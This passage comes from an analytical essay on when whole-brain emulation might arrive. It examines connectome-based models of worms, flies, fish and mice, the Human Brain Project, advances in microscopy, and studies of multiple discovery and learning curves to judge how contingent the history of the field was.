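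Part of the reason is that the scan behind the connectome covered the brain and not the body. Andregg says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that the team therefore couldn't trace the motor neurons. Eon also calls the visual system's activity "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does. The company warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

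The Carboncopies Foundation, a group that wants brain emulation to succeed, objects that such a body can hide a faulty brain. If the body can already walk on its own, and its surroundings offer one obvious task at a time, nearly any signal from the brain will produce behaviour that looks sensible. The foundation would instead look inside the model to check whether the virtual fly has the same internal compass as a real one and responds differently in different states. For an upload, it would also check whether the model contains a particular fly's memories. Eon Systems acknowledges that learning and internal states are largely missing.

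Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington built what they called a digital sphinx to demonstrate the problem. They connected a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained another network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* said the work deliberately reduced Eon's claim to triviality.

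The comparison depends on how Eon built its fly, and accounts differ. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Eon's account mentions only imitation learning and links set by hand. If Eon's account is right, training had less opportunity to make up for a wrong brain than it had in the sphinx. But Eon reports no run with shuffled wiring, the control that made the 2024 feeding result convincing. Philip Shiu, who led that work and is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy". The embodied version is a useful test bed, but the 2024 experiments remain the better evidence of what a connectome can predict.

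### Fish, mice and a human-sized model

Larval zebrafish are transparent, so a microscope can follow most of their roughly 100,000 neurons. ZAPBench, a public benchmark released in 2025, uses recordings of over 70,000 neurons from a fish performing behavioural tasks. Competing programs receive part of the recording and predict what the neurons do next. Schons describes early attempts that treat each neuron's activity as a series of numbers or the whole recording as a video.

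A program can do well on ZAPBench without reproducing any of the fish's mechanisms, so a high score would not make it an emulation. When researchers finish mapping the fish's wiring, they can give it to the same program and see how much its predictions improve. Because the wiring and the recorded activity will come from the same animal, differences between individuals could not explain a poor result. If the wiring barely helped, researchers would have good reason to look for missing information in synaptic strengths or chemical signals.

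Mouse researchers already have such a combination for a small piece of brain. In the MICrONS project, several American institutions recorded about 75,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. Neurons that responded similarly to the videos were more likely to connect, further evidence that wiring and function are related.

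This has not produced an emulation of the cubic millimetre, let alone of the mouse. Many axons entering it come from neurons elsewhere in the brain, whose activity nobody recorded. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even where researchers have matched wiring and activity, the maps often lack the molecular detail that models need.

Researchers building earlier rodent models had to guess most of the wiring. For a 2020 model of about 52,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, they inferred the connections from many separate experiments and tuned them until the model's firing resembled recordings. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort that began in 2005, published a model of 4.2 million rat neurons. Both models are much larger than the worm's nervous system, but neither is based on a complete map of the tissue it represents.

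The Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons is an extreme case of this. It had computing power on the scale of a human brain, but its builders extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which Schons says was of one of them. More chips would have made the model faster without making its wiring any more like that person's. The worm's modellers had nearly the opposite problem, because they had real wiring and plenty of computing power but knew too little about what each connection does.

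### A missing input, neglect or bad luck

These cases show that a connectome and computing power are not sufficient for emulation, so a forecast needs at least one more input. Anyone who reads the roadmap's hardware dates as arrival years leaves that input out. Sandberg's 2014 model includes a separate term for neuroscience. The worm's 40-year wait doesn't contradict the range he chose for that term, because he counts from the start of an industrial effort, and nobody has made one for the worm.

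It is harder to say why the missing knowledge has taken so long, because the worm is only one case of a late Y in the formula Y = f(H, I, U). If every attempt with the same wiring and computing would also have been late, the forecast left out an input. Money and staff are inputs too, and both were low. If most reruns of history with the same money and staff would have produced a worm emulation by now, the delay was bad luck.

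Forty years of failure since 1986 is only weak evidence of an obstacle deeper than a missing idea, because so few people tried. Suppose, for illustration, that only a good idea is missing, and that one small group has a 30 per cent chance of finding it in any decade. The chance of four failed decades in a row is then 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. With three such groups working independently, it falls to 1.4 per cent, so the same forty years of failure would be strong evidence of a deeper obstacle if the field had been large.

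Neglect probably doesn't explain the whole delay, though. Neuroscientists first used optogenetics to control neurons in 2005, so nobody could have run Leifer's experiment for almost two decades after the connectome appeared. More money might have led to the technique sooner, but it isn't obvious that a worm project would have invented it.

Results from other species help only a little, because each animal is difficult in different ways. Most worm neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage, whereas zebrafish neurons produce spikes, as human neurons do. The failure to emulate the worm may therefore make larger brains look harder to emulate in some respects than they are, even though they have far more neurons. The fly, fish and worm projects also share methods and ideas, so they aren't independent trials.

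A well-funded attempt on the worm would be more informative. Zanichelli and colleagues mention proposals to use optogenetics to measure how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. If a team did this and had an accurate model of the worm a few years later, that would suggest the field had lacked data that money could buy. If the model still failed with nearly every neuron measured, something else would have to be missing. To learn how much luck matters, funders would instead have to give several separate teams the same data and budget and see how far apart they finished.

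## Historical cases behind today's forecasts

No funder has yet run such a trial with several teams, so evidence about how the past shaped today's inputs has to come from historical cases.

Nobody seems to have published a counterfactual history of brain emulation or of connectomics, the mapping of neural connections. The closest thing is *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, a review from the Blue Brain Project. It follows brain research from the first observations of nerve cells to the present and proposes simulation as the next phase, so it is a history of how the field led to the project's own work. Anyone who wants to know where else the field might have gone has to start from documented events and guess what would have happened without them, and some of those guesses are much safer than others.

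### The block-face microscope of 1981 and 2004

For decades, researchers mapped brain tissue in three dimensions by cutting it into fragile slices by hand and keeping the slices in order. John White started on the worm's wiring in 1969, and the project took 15 years, as Jékely recounts in *Large-volume EM and connectomics* (2025). A 1986 study took four years to reconstruct four retinal cells, according to Guerin and Lippens in *Correlative light and volume electron microscopy (vCLEM)* (2021).

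In 1981 Steve Leighton of the NIH described a way to avoid handling the slices. He put a miniature cutting machine inside an electron microscope and photographed the face of the block. After each picture, the knife shaved off a layer and exposed the next. The shavings could be discarded, and a solid block distorts much less than a loose slice.

*Development of protocols for the first serial block-face scanning electron microscopy* (Goggin, Ho and colleagues, 2020) describes the prototype that Leighton built with Alan Kuzirian. A glass knife cut the block. Oxygen plasma then etched the plastic faster than the tissue, leaving the cells in relief, and a gold coating carried off electric charge so the microscope could record a clean image. The fastest cycle took ten minutes.

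The machine remained a prototype for two decades. Then Denk and Horstmann (2004), in *Serial Block-Face Scanning Electron Microscopy to Reconstruct Three-Dimensional Tissue Nanostructure*, presented an automated version that needed neither plasma nor gold. They let a little water vapour into the chamber to carry off the charge. They also detected electrons bouncing back from the heavy metal in the stained tissue, which gave enough contrast on a flat surface. One of their stacks contained 365 slices, each 63 nanometres thick. The company Gatan later sold the device.

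This was not invented independently. The 2004 paper credits Leighton, and Goggin and colleagues trace the later work to a meeting where Leighton and Kuzirian talked to Denk.

Kuzirian told them that the first version failed to catch on because it lacked funding, many researchers were turning to confocal microscopes (light microscopes that also produce three-dimensional images), and the equipment of the time needed a high vacuum and stored its pictures on film or video. Denk and Horstmann suggest that microscopes able to work with some gas in the chamber were not widely available, and that digital storage was at an early stage. Guerin and Lippens also blame the computers of the time. These are recollections and guesses from decades later, one of them from an inventor of the neglected machine, but in all of them the surrounding technology wasn't ready. Only the lack of funding could easily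 have been different.

A grant to Leighton in 1981 would probably have led to some useful small stacks in the 1980s, but no large map until computers had improved. At ten minutes a slice, his prototype could have produced a stack of 365 in 61 hours. A cubic millimetre of brain would have taken 20,000 slices of 50 nanometres and at least 139 days, which is tolerable. But at one byte for every 10-nanometre pixel, the pictures would have filled 200 terabytes, or 20 million of the ten-megabyte hard disks that IBM put in a personal computer in 1983. People would also have had to trace every neuron by hand.

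Denk could also have worked on something else. He had already invented two-photon microscopy, an important way of imaging living tissue, and had directed a department at a Max Planck institute since 1999, according to The Kavli Prize's *Winfried Denk*. That post presumably let him spend years on an awkward instrument that others had abandoned.

Without him, biologists would still have had other ways to automate the work. Researchers had used a beam of ions to shave down a mite inside an electron microscope in the early 1990s, and another team applied this method to cells and tissues in 2006. Other laboratories built machines that collect slices on tape and have since used them for large projects on mouse brains. *Volume electron microscopy* describes these two approaches and his as having developed in parallel. Later gains also came from elsewhere, such as microscopes with 61 beams, which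 cut the time needed to image a fly larva's brain from over a year to under a month, according to The Scientist's *The Expansion of Volume Electron Microscopy*.

So losing Denk's version might have delayed automated imaging by two or three years. It would have affected mainly the cost of scanning, and scanning is the last requirement to be met in only 8 per cent of the successful scenarios on Sandberg's main data. By the arithmetic for short delays, losing two years in scanning alone would postpone emulation by about two months. Apart from cost, the loss would have made almost no difference, because all three methods produce similar grey images of cell membranes. The only other difference I can't rule out as important is that block-face cutting destroys each slice, whereas a slice on tape can be imaged again.

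### Markram's promise and the European money

Henry Markram, who had run the Blue Brain Project since 2005, said of simulating a human brain in a 2009 TED talk, "We can do it within 10 years" (quoted in Scientific American). In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two long-term research programmes meant to boost European industry. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. The €1 billion usually cited is the amount it was promised.

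Other neuroscientists objected early. Haim Sompolinsky called the ten-year goal "a fantasy" (Scientific American, *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense*). In 2014 the project's board planned to cut back its experimental and cognitive neuroscience, and on 7 July critics published a letter of protest that eventually gathered over 800 signatures. The letter, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), still calls for "a significant collective investment" in understanding the brain. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, one of the critics, Zach Mainen, complained that the project was a narrow computing effort with no realistic plan for understanding how the brain works.

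The European Commission replied within weeks that it trusted the evaluation already under way but would look at the project's management, according to Science|Business's *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014). By the following summer, the project had new governance and was becoming a supplier of computing tools and models for other neuroscientists, as described in the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015).

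The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports over 3,000 publications from 155 institutions, and the European Commission highlights its atlas of the human brain. Blue Brain had released a model of 30,000 rat neurons in 2015. *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* puts this at 0.15 per cent of the rat's brain. If a rat has three times as many neurons as a mouse, as Schons says, the true share is nearer 0.014 per cent.

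The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung had identified two gaps that more computing could not fill. The first, he says in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, was that Blue Brain had realistic model neurons but no connectome of the cortex to show how to connect them. The second was that there was nothing to check the result against. In Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, a film-maker who followed Markram for a decade recalls having no answer when Seung asked how anybody would know whether the simulated activity was right or wrong.

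For this reason, the protest's success probably made little difference to the arrival date. If the critics had stayed quiet, the project might have spent several more years on simulation and ended up with a bigger model whose wiring was still guesswork. The Fudan team built a model of that kind in 2024.

The original award could more easily have gone the other way, since it depended on one funder's choice of two winners. If Markram had lost, the money would probably have gone to a candidate in an unrelated field. Research related to emulation would have received €607 million less, but this might have delayed emulation only slightly, because neither an atlas nor computing tools supplied the missing wiring and recordings. The project may even have done harm. In 2014 Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* discussed a fear that large projects that failed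 to deliver would turn the public against neuroscience, but nobody has measured whether this happened.

The more tempting counterfactual is that Europe spent the same money on connectomics. At $1.10 to the euro, €607 million is about $670 million.

| Purchase | Price of one | What $670 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse connectome at Wellcome's 2023 estimate | $7.2 billion to $21.3 billion | 3 to 9 per cent of one |
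| Mouse connectome on E11 Bio's plan | $100 million | Six |
| Fruit fly connectome at $100 per neuron | $14 million | About 48 |
| Schons's scanning and recording pipeline for small animals | About $100 million | Six |

The two rows for the mouse differ mainly in whether they assume the new methods work throughout a brain. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* attributes the lower cost estimate to E11 Bio, which would be doing much of the work.

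None of these prices was available in 2013, because expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER did not exist yet. The long-run trend, a tenfold fall every 17 years, puts the cost of mapping one neuron that year at about $430. At that price a fly brain would have cost $60 million, and the whole budget would have paid for eleven. Nobody needed that many, so a sensible programme would have mapped one or two and spent the rest on better tools, though nobody can say how soon those would have worked.

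Still, this case comes closer than any other here to showing dependence with inputs held fixed. Both histories have the same funding and could have the same number of staff. If the alternative programme had produced a convincing emulation of a fish or fly five years earlier than in actual history, human emulation might also come about five years earlier on Schons's plan, where each stage waits for the one before. In Sandberg's model, a five-year head start for scanning and neuroscience brings human emulation forward by at most 2.2 years on average. If the cost of scanning and the knowledge of neurons also count as inputs and are held fixed, nearly all of the gain disappears, since it came through them.

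The best reason to doubt that a European connectomics programme would have led to earlier emulation is that the worm's wiring map did not lead to one. If recordings of activity are the bottleneck, the programme would have finished its maps early and then waited for recordings like everybody else. To gain time, it would have needed to spend a good part of its money on recording.

### American funding

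The American BRAIN Initiative, which began at about the same time, was not built around a single model. Bio-IT World reported that the NIH wanted $4.5 billion for it over 12 years, or $375 million a year. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in the past ten years, so this programme could account for almost half of the average yearly total.

In 2021 the NIH BRAIN Initiative and the US Department of Energy reported that mapping the brains of mammals would require faster automated imaging, more computing and better AI. Two years later, the NIH launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million mapping programme. It increased funding for scanning methods, but after so much preparation, its approval probably didn't depend on one person's vote. If it had failed to win approval in 2023, its supporters could have tried again.

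MICrONS, the project that recorded and mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, looks more accidental. Its main funder was IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, which hoped studying the cortex would improve machine learning. Few agencies have both that interest and that much money. Without IARPA, a dataset combining wiring and activity on this scale might have come several years later. The strongest objection is that MICrONS hasn't yet led to an emulation of even that cubic millimetre, so the delay might have made little difference to when whole-brain emulation arrives.

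More recently, the BRAIN Initiative's annual budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. If such cuts slowed both scanning and neuroscience by a year, they would delay emulation as much as starting the research a year late. That may be too pessimistic, because private donors or other governments could replace some of the money, and the Harvard-led work on mouse hippocampus seems to have continued without the NIH.

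If money and staff are held fixed, a budget cut by definition has no effect except through the loss of experience that a head count doesn't measure, such as knowing how to slice ten thousand tissue sections in a row without losing one.

### Chips for games and networks for photographs

IARPA paid for brain maps in the hope of improving AI, but so far AI has helped brain mapping more than the maps have helped AI. Neuroscientists owe automatic tracing largely to two developments unrelated to brain mapping. Companies developed graphics chips for video games, and computer scientists found that the same chips could train neural networks with many layers, a method called deep learning. In 2012 a network trained on two gaming cards won a contest by recognising objects in photographs far more accurately than its rivals, and deep learning spread quickly to other kinds of image.

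Seung's group had already trained small networks of the same type on electron microscope images by 2007, and Denk described his own group's analysis as a mixture of human annotation and machine learning. But brain researchers depended on chips that the brain-mapping market could never have paid to develop.

Automatic tracing has greatly reduced the labour of mapping neurons. At the 1986 retina study's rate of one cell a year, mapping the fruit fly's 140,000 neurons would have taken 140,000 years, though this overstates the tracing time because the rate included cutting and photographing the tissue. With software doing the first pass, people spend 20 to 30 minutes correcting each fly neuron, or 23 to 35 person-years for the whole brain. Without automatic tracing, probably no one would have finished a fly connectome, which the 2024 model of the fly's brain required.

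It is hard to predict what would have happened without video games, because so much else would have been different. Film studios, engineers and scientists would still have wanted chips that do many calculations at once, but far fewer would have been sold, probably at higher prices. A smaller change, such as the 2012 team not entering the contest, is easier to assess. Suitable chips were already on sale and other groups were training networks on them, so I guess deep learning would have been delayed by a year or two.

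Losing the games market could have caused a longer delay. If it had set the whole computing curve back by three years, Sandberg's main data imply that emulation would arrive between 1.7 and three years later on average. More expensive tracing would add to that delay, but only in scenarios where scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met.

Of all the events considered here, the growth of the games industry is the strongest candidate for having moved the date of emulation by years, because it helped to pay for the chips on which people developed modern AI. There is a good argument against this if people do the remaining research themselves, since hardware may no longer be the bottleneck and cheap chips have done little to help emulate the worm. The argument fails if AGI arrives first and does the research, because AI then affects the date whichever technology would otherwise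 have come last.

If a forecast takes the price of computing and the cost of tracing as given, most of the effect disappears. The rest comes from any change the same chips made to the date of AGI, and it disappears too if the forecast also takes that date as given.

### Expansion microscopy

Fei Chen, Paul Tillberg and Edward Boyden of MIT introduced expansion microscopy in 2015. Their first version enlarged tissue about 4.5-fold and could distinguish details roughly 70 nanometres apart, which is too coarse for the thinnest axons. Tavakoli and colleagues could trace every neuron in a piece of expanded cortex only ten years later, after work by several other groups.

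The ingredients were old. Around 1980, the physicist Toyoichi Tanaka, also at MIT, had studied how charged gels swell in water, and manufacturers had long used a similar gel in nappies. Biologists had been attaching fluorescent antibodies to proteins for decades. The most recent precursor was CLARITY, which a Stanford team published in 2013. This method sets a brain in a gel and washes out the fats to make the tissue transparent.

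The materials had been available for about 35 years before anybody combined them, perhaps because few people had a reason to look for the idea until brain mapping became ambitious and CLARITY made gels familiar. Tissue treated with CLARITY also swells somewhat in water, so many laboratories were already seeing a small version of the effect. This suggests that without these three people the method would have arrived a few years later, though no rival is known to have been close to publishing it in 2015. The idea may instead have been hard to think of, in which case it might have taken another decade without them, but I find this less plausible.

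A three-year delay would have held up cheap scanning. It might also have held up neuroscience, because expanded tissue keeps its protein labels. In Sandberg's model, whole-brain emulation would arrive about three months later if only scanning slips, and about 16 months later if neuroscience slips with it. If hardware is never the bottleneck, emulation could be delayed by close to the full three years.

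It would matter more if nobody had ever invented expansion microscopy. A first mouse connectome would then cost roughly three to five times the hoped-for $100 million. If the cost per neuron kept falling at its old rate, it would take 8 to 13 years to make up that difference. A rich funder could pay the higher price instead of waiting, but that would be much harder for a human brain, where the electron microscopes alone might cost tens of billions of dollars. The savings from expansion are still projections, though, and one co-author of the 2025 report that favours the method is a member of Boyden's laboratory, as Schons discloses.

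Other methods might have filled part of the gap. Some light microscopes can resolve details a few tens of nanometres apart without expanding the tissue, by controlling which molecules glow at a given moment. Their inventors won a Nobel Prize in 2014. These microscopes keep the protein labels, but they tend to be slow and to work best near the surface of a sample. Synchrotron X-rays can go deeper and might be much faster, but they show very little about proteins. Either method might have improved a good deal with ten years of the effort that went into expansion, so it would be unfair to compare today's expansion microscopy with these methods as they were in 2015.

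If we hold the cost of scanning fixed, the remaining factor is the protein labels. Software might eventually infer much of the same information from the shapes in electron microscope images, but somebody would first need labelled tissue to learn how the shapes correspond to the labels.

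## Studies of whether inventions would have come anyway

Nobody can observe how the years since 2015 would have gone without the inventors of expansion microscopy, so any estimate of the delay their absence would have caused is a guess about a single case. Social scientists have looked for patterns across many cases. Some have counted discoveries that several people made independently, and others have followed research fields after their leaders died. Economists have studied whether prices fall because time passes or because manufacturers gain experience.

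### Discoveries made more than once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at roughly the same time. They concluded that someone will inevitably make an invention once its preconditions are in place.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further and held that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, historians need a special explanation only for singletons, discoveries made by one person alone. According to the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, one of his examples was Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. Merton also thought scientists hurry to publish because they expect a rival to make the same discovery soon. In the London Review of Books, John Hedley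 Brooke summarises this as the claim that singletons are "merely forestalled multiples". For example, Darwin thought of natural selection first, but Wallace reached the idea independently before Darwin had published it.

No historical record could count against this argument, because someone else might also have made any discovery credited to one person if that person had been slower. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

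Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and many investigators are paying attention. His claim implies that history matters little if those inputs are held fixed, but it leaves open whether a different past would have supplied them.

Lists of multiples also depend on which inventions the compiler counts as independent. A careless compiler might include block-face microscopy, although Denk had talked to its earlier inventors. No list can include ideas that nobody found.

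### Chance and the ideas nobody finds

In the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton replied that chance alone would produce plenty of multiples. Suppose that many people are working on each idea and that each has a small, independent chance of success. The number of people who find a given idea then follows a Poisson distribution. If an idea has m successes on average, the probability of exactly k is

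P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

If ideas are discovered once on average, 37 per cent of them (e⁻¹) have no discoverer, another 37 per cent have one, and 26 per cent have more than one.

| Average successes per idea | Never found | Found once | Found more than once | Found ideas with only one discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 4% | 86% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 16% |

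In the middle row, nobody finds 368 of the 1,000 ideas. Of the 632 that are found, 58 per cent have only one discoverer and would have gone unfound, at least for the period in question, if that person had done something else. Historians could still compile a list of the 264 multiples, far longer than Ogburn and Thomas's, and might conclude from it that discovery was inevitable.

The average should rise with the number of people searching, so a crowded field would resemble the bottom row, where Merton is nearly right, and a small field would resemble the top row. Simonton's model therefore doesn't show that inventions depend on individuals in general. It shows that a list of multiples can't tell us whether they do without an estimate of how many ideas people missed, and models that fit the multiples equally well can give different estimates.

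Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test Merton's theory without searching for cases by hand. Merton had 264 and Simonton eventually collected 1,434. They used the disruption index, which measures whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) ÷ (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, Nⱼ the number that cite both it and its references, and Nₖ the number that cite only its references. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers with D above 0.2 and grouped them by most-cited reference. They treated each group as a multiple discovery, reasoning that its members had displaced the same earlier work.

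Large groups were more common than expected under a Poisson distribution, as they also were in Merton's and Simonton's lists and in a database of protein structures. Li and colleagues concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable, although Merton's mathematics was wrong.

The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. Their data also omit ideas nobody found, and two papers can displace the same reference without making the same discovery. One of their examples is the double helix, which they say Franklin and Gosling proposed independently of Watson and Crick. The two proposals weren't independent, because Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray results.

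*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that one missing citation can move the index from −1 to 1. This happens if a paper has only one reference and is cited only once, and the citing author forgets to cite that reference too. The index can also hide real multiples. If two teams announce the same discovery, the slower team cites the faster one, and everyone afterwards cites both, then the slower team's paper scores −1 and Li and colleagues' method would leave it out.

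There may be more large groups than expected because some ideas are easier than others. Suppose half of all ideas have 1.8 discoverers on average and half have 0.2, so the overall average is still one. Ideas with six or more discoverers become almost nine times as common, but the share that nobody finds also rises, from 37 to 49 per cent. So some famous inventions can have many independent discoverers even if a large number of hard or neglected ideas depend on one person.

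### How long a replacement would take

For a forecast, how long a discovery would have been delayed matters more than whether it was inevitable. Merton's point about forestalled multiples connects the two. Suppose that without the actual discoverer, the rest of the field would have needed five years on average, with the same chance of success each year, and that rivals hear the news after a year and stop. A second team then succeeds independently in only 1 − e^(−1/5), or 18 per cent, of cases. The other 82 per cent look like singletons, although all of them would eventually have come anyway.

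The lack of a known rival is only weak evidence that an invention would otherwise have come much later. Nobody else seems to have been close to publishing expansion microscopy when it appeared in 2015. If a replacement would have taken three years on average, the chance of seeing no rival within a year was 72 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if it would have taken ten. Seeing no rival therefore raises the odds of the ten-year delay relative to the three-year one by only about a quarter. A long period in which the materials existed and nobody combined them is better evidence that the idea was hard, unless people had little reason to look for it.

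### When a leading scientist dies

Deaths are closer to an experiment, because they remove people for reasons mostly unrelated to the state of their field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They used a program that finds articles on similar topics to identify 3,076 small subfields around these scientists' recent papers, then compared them with 31,142 similar subfields in which the leading scientist had lived.

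After a scientist died, their former co-authors published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 per cent more, and within five years their extra papers fully offset the decline. The total rose by about 5 per cent, though the true change could have been zero. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most-cited 1 per cent of their year rose by 38 per cent. Many of the additional papers drew on research from outside the subfield, which suggests that the death changed the direction of the work more than the amount.

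The study supports the view that somebody else usually steps in, but three details weaken it as evidence about dates. The totals exclude the dead scientist's own papers, so a subfield could lose something important without any fall in the count. The newcomers' overall output didn't rise, so they were writing less on other subjects. And the median age at death was 61, when most of these scientists had probably already made their best-known discoveries, so their deaths differ from the loss of an inventor before the invention.

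Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields that need expensive, specialised equipment, where insiders may control who can use it. They found effects of similar size in subfields that rely on large clinical trials, but those made up only a tenth of the subfields they studied. Brain mapping may more closely resemble the fields they warn about, since a newcomer needs a microscope that can cost millions of dollars and someone who knows how to run it.

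### Expulsions, wars and lost equipment

Germany's universities recovered less well from losing many scientists at once. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists with those of Allied bombing. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, even in the long run, while losing 10 per cent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. Waldinger also found that the dismissal of star scientists did much more damage.

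These results are compatible with those of Azoulay and colleagues, because the two studies measure different losses. American outsiders were free to enter a subfield after a scientist died, whereas German departments lost people while their government was driving away many of the possible replacements. A department's loss can also be much larger than the world's. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in other countries, so a date that depends on research worldwide would have moved less than German output did.

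Scientists can also lose access to knowledge without losing colleagues, as happened after 1914, when the First World War cut off scientists in the Allied countries from those in the Central powers, chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary. A boycott prolonged the separation. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. Because the war disrupted both groups, the comparison helps separate the effect of losing foreign knowledge from the general disruption.

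Scientists who had depended on foreign work became less productive, introducing fewer new scientific terms and fewer that later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues found that the fall was twice as large for scientists who relied on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who relied on the top 3 per cent. The best ideas seem to be much harder to replace than good ones. For a forecast, though, this is mainly evidence of total dependence on history, because the war affected science through one of its inputs, knowledge.

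Modern laboratories may depend more on equipment than German ones did in the 1940s. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less, and the effect lasted. Connectomics laboratories rely on custom microscopes adjusted over years, so this study is probably a better guide to how damage would affect them than the bombing of ordinary university buildings.

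### Whether prices fall with time or with production

Even if somebody else would have made every invention, a different past could have left the technology more expensive. Economists describe falling prices in two ways. Under Moore's law, in its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If there had been fewer buyers, prices in any given year would be higher under Wright's law but the same under Moore's law.

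A formula can combine both laws. If Z is everything produced so far and t is time,

cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

where b measures the effect of experience and a the effect of everything else that improves with time. Ordinary sales figures rarely reveal which effect is larger. If cumulative production doubles every two years, then "20 per cent cheaper per doubling" and "20 per cent cheaper every two years" predict exactly the same prices. Cause and effect can also run backwards, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

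Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War to get around both problems. Military need, rather than cost, largely determined how much the armed forces ordered. Orders also rose and then fell, so output did not simply grow with time. Ford, for example, began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and had fallen sharply by the following spring. The labour hours needed per car kept falling even as output dropped, as one would expect if cumulative production matters more than the current rate.

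| Wartime data | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the total fall explained by time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, from 152 series on ships, aircraft and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues concluded that experience and time mattered about equally, both in an earlier version of their paper and in the published one, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022). This is an average across products that differed widely, and in the contract data the effect of experience disappears if each branch can have its own time trend. Many wartime factories also made one fixed design in huge numbers, whereas chip makers replace their designs every few years. An even split is therefore only a starting point for chips.

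The combined formula gives a useful rule for steadily growing industries. If a changed past has only a fraction of the cumulative production in every year, its prices lag by

delay = share of the price fall due to experience × time production takes to grow by the missing factor

If cumulative chip production doubles every two years and experience explains half the fall in price, making half as many chips every year would delay each price level by one year. Making an eighth as many, which is three fewer doublings, would delay it by three years. If experience explained all of the fall, the delays would be two and six years, and if it explained none, there would be no delay.

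The example of a world without video games assumed a three-year delay. On these illustrative figures, games would have to account for seven-eighths of cumulative production to cause a delay that long. That share seems far too high for chips in general, but it isn't absurd for the graphics chips on which researchers first trained deep networks. Games could also have encouraged companies to design such chips earlier, an effect that a formula based on quantities leaves out.

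So few microscopes exist that a single funder could order as many of one type as manufacturers have ever built, which no single buyer could do with chips. But the savings might be modest. At the wartime rates, raising cumulative production tenfold would reduce the cost by 12 to 39 per cent, far too little to make electron microscopes affordable for imaging a whole human brain. A new method can save much more, but past prices for an old method are little help in predicting when somebody will invent its replacement.

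### Keyboards and competing methods

Experience can also lead people to stay with whatever they happened to start with, which economists call path dependence. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from the 1870s. Typists learned the layout, so offices bought machines that used it, which gave the next typists a reason to learn it too. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a rival layout that he claimed was faster. David cited US Navy tests from the 1940s in which retraining typists paid for itself within about ten days. Even so, hardly anyone switched to Dvorak's layout.

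In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur used a model to explain how small accidents could decide which of two competing technologies wins, if each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. For example, laboratories might be choosing between two ways of scanning brains, with half of them preferring one method by 5.5 points and half preferring the other by the same amount. Each earlier user adds one point to a method's value, because there is more software and advice to share. Laboratories choose one at a time, in random order. Once either method leads by six laboratories, its advantage outweighs any laboratory's preference, and every later laboratory picks it. This takes 36 choices on average. Each method wins in half of all reruns, and the difference is due entirely to chance, because the preferences and the number of laboratories are the same every time.

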